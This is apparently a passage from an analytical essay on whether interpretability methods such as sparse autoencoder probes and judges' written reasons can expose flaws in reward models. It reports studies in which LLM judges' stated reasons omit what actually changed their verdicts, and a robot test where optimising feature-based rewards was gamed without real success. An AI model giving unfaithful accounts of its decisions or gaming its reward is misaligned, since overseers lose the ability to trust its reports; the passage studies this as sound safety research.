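The team compared linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the activations, with probes that used only a few autoencoder features. The team reasoned that the second kind, limited to a few nameable features, would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. The linear probe had an AUC above 0.999 even on the shifted prompts. No single feature could fit the training set. A probe using about 20 features fitted it and did well on familiar test prompts, but did distinctly worse on the shifted ones.

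The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations. Their AUC was lower than that of probes trained on the original activations, by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on shifted ones. The autoencoder had therefore discarded information that mattered mainly on shifted prompts. Anyone who checks an autoencoder's explanation of a reward model only on familiar responses could likewise underestimate the importance of what the autoencoder discarded.

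Smith and colleagues were unsure how much to conclude, because harmful intent might not be a combination of a few simple concepts, or the autoencoder might have failed to learn those concepts. The autoencoder might also represent spurious patterns as cleanly as real ones, in which case using few features would not protect against them.

Linear probes are not always robust either. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested probes for whether a model represents a question as answerable, and found that both kinds of probe did much worse on one unfamiliar dataset than on the others. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows that when a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, a linear probe can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. Linear probes also need labelled examples of a concept chosen in advance, so they are poor tools for finding shortcuts that nobody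 suspects.

Finding no suspicious feature is also weak reassurance, because sparse autoencoders can miss most of the features that are there. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used synthetic data with known true features, and their autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

### Good reasoning or finished answers

A feature's name can also be wrong on familiar data if the feature responds to something that usually accompanies the named property. The August 2026 study by Nagilla and colleagues is useful mainly for its controls for this error. They collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions, then trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on a language model's activations for these texts.

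They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when examples lie much closer to their own group than to the other and near 0 when the groups overlap. With all the features, the score was 0.005. After they kept only the features that separated the groups individually and projected the result into a simpler space, it was 0.79. It would be tempting to call the selected features "good reasoning", but three controls count against that name:

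- A classifier that used only word frequencies, with no access to the network, separated the groups with an AUC of 0.75 on held-out solutions.
- Length, a properly closed reasoning section and a boxed final answer gave an AUC of 0.70 between them. Of the high-reward solutions, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones.
- An autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not separate the groups. Even its 50 most discriminating features gave a silhouette of only 0.02.

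Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly track whether a solution is complete, and that the score of 0.79 comes from fitting and selecting features on the same examples. The second conclusion is better supported. The word-frequency classifier did about as well after they removed digits and answer formatting, so the groups also differed in other ways. The controls show that superficial cues are enough to separate the groups, but nobody changed those cues and measured the effect on the features. "Complete solution" is therefore still a hypothesis about what the features track, though a more plausible one than "good reasoning".

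Such mistakes would matter more if developers trained on the explanations, as Hubinger's plan requires. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes a small robot test in which researchers selected actions that strongly activated autoencoder features associated with success. The feature-based reward rose, but the robot did not succeed more often.

### What written reasons leave out

Generative reward models often give written reasons for their verdicts. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these reasons mention what changed a verdict by adding irrelevant labels to pairs of responses. In one test, the labels dated one response to 1950 and the other to 2025. The researchers then swapped the labels without changing the responses. For four of the six judges, the table shows how much the swap changed the rate of choosing the first response, and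 how often the judges' reasons mentioned the dates.

| Judge | Factual answers: change | Factual answers: mentions | Creative writing: change | Creative writing: mentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |

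Claude 3 Haiku's choices on creative writing changed by 71 points when only the labels changed, but its reasons never mentioned the dates. The reasons therefore left out a cause of the verdicts. However, the judges were general-purpose models, some of them now old, and the prescribed format put the verdict before the reason. Generative reward models usually write their reasons first, so the reasons could affect the verdict.

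Writing the reasons first may not be enough, because a misleading cue can change them too. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that cues about length and confidence shifted both the verdicts and the explanations for identical summaries. In one remedy it tests, the judge writes notes on each criterion, with quoted passages, and then ranks the summaries from those notes alone. A cue could still affect which passages the judge quotes.

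*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models' reasons are good by comparing them with those of human annotators. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini picked the better response about equally often, but o3-mini's reasons matched the human ones only about half as well as o3's. When a user wanted adverts of at most 100 characters, for example, o3-mini praised a response for having "Under 100 Characters" in its heading, while o3 checked the lengths.

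A judge's reasons can help predict how well a policy trained with it will perform, even if they don't show what caused its verdicts. *R-Align* used Gemini 3 Pro to compare judges' reasons with reference reasons. Among correct verdicts on one benchmark, RRM-32B's reasons missed the deciding factor 59% of the time, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. These two judges had similar accuracy but produced very different policies. Across the judges tested, policy performance correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the share of cases in which both verdict and reasons were right, but at only 0.22 to 0.38 with verdict accuracy alone. *R-Align* tested only a handful of judges, so the exact correlations mean little, but the difference between the two ranges is large.

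Training on verdicts alone made Qwen3-14B slightly more accurate on that benchmark but raised its share of unsound reasons from 40% to 47%. Rewarding it only when both its verdict and its reasons were right lowered the share to 29%, and the policy trained with this judge did better. *Judging the Justification* (2026) uses no reference reasons and instead trains on whether the reasons support the verdict. Both methods should produce better arguments, but a judge could learn to write a sound argument for a choice it had made on other grounds. Testing whether swapping irrelevant labels changes the judge's choice, both before and after such training, would help show whether this happens.

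### When there is no feature to name

A reward model that gives higher scores to longer answers makes the same kind of mistake whenever the longer answer is not the better one. Inspection has a reasonable chance of finding the cause, because people can name it and it also affects scores on familiar responses. Scores can also be erratic on responses unlike any in the training data, and in those cases inspection may find nothing.

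Suppose a reward model has a fixed hidden representation with one direction, z, that equals 0 for every training response. Training changes the final layer's weights only along differences between the representations of the compared responses, so without weight decay, which shrinks all weights, the weight on z keeps its random starting value. If that value is 0.2, an unfamiliar response with z = 10 gains 2 points, enough to turn an even choice into a predicted preference of 88%. With another random seed, the weight might be −0.2, and the same response would lose 2 points. An explanation based on familiar responses would leave out z because it contributes nothing to their scores.

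Retraining with several seeds would expose this flaw, because the copies would disagree. Hubinger's plan handles untouched regions separately, by having the agent halt there. That requires a reliable way to recognise unfamiliar inputs, and the score-based measure that LeVine and colleagues tested on translated summaries was only moderately good at this.

Pathmanathan and Huang's guided search found good responses that reward models scored too low. Changing named attributes mostly failed to find these responses, which suggests that failures without an obvious name are common. However, each method had only one attempt per example, and more attempts or better attributes might have found some of them. Pathmanathan and Huang then added corrected failures to the training data, without needing to explain them first, and the new reward models were on average more robust to padding, repetition, capital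 letters and misspellings.

### Explanations as suggestions for tests

Defenders of inspection can reply that an explanation is useful if it suggests which shift to test next, even if it isn't true on unseen inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) supports using interpretability to design such tests, but acknowledges that current methods have great difficulty detecting generalisation failures.

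Explanations have a better record when researchers use them to form hypotheses and then test these. Michaud and colleagues guessed from a saliency map that their network's output depended on whether a goal had disappeared, and confirmed this with a few handmade images. The DeepMind team noticed that one of the autoencoder's best features for detecting harmful prompts seemed to respond to question marks, then found that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the main comparison, so the autoencoder contributed to the linear probe's excellent result by helping to clean the data.

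Mislabelled features do little harm here, because a wrong guess leads only to one unnecessary test. Explanations can help researchers decide what to test, but easier methods sometimes lead to the same ideas. Kantamneni and colleagues used autoencoder features to find that the AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human-written ones with a space. They then found the same flaw by checking which words most strongly activated an ordinary linear classifier.

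Accepting this reply also means giving up part of the original conclusion. If every suspicion needs a new test, the evidence of failure comes from the test, and inspection helps only with the shifts it leads researchers to test. A reward model that passes all of those tests may still have a flaw that none of its explanations suggested.
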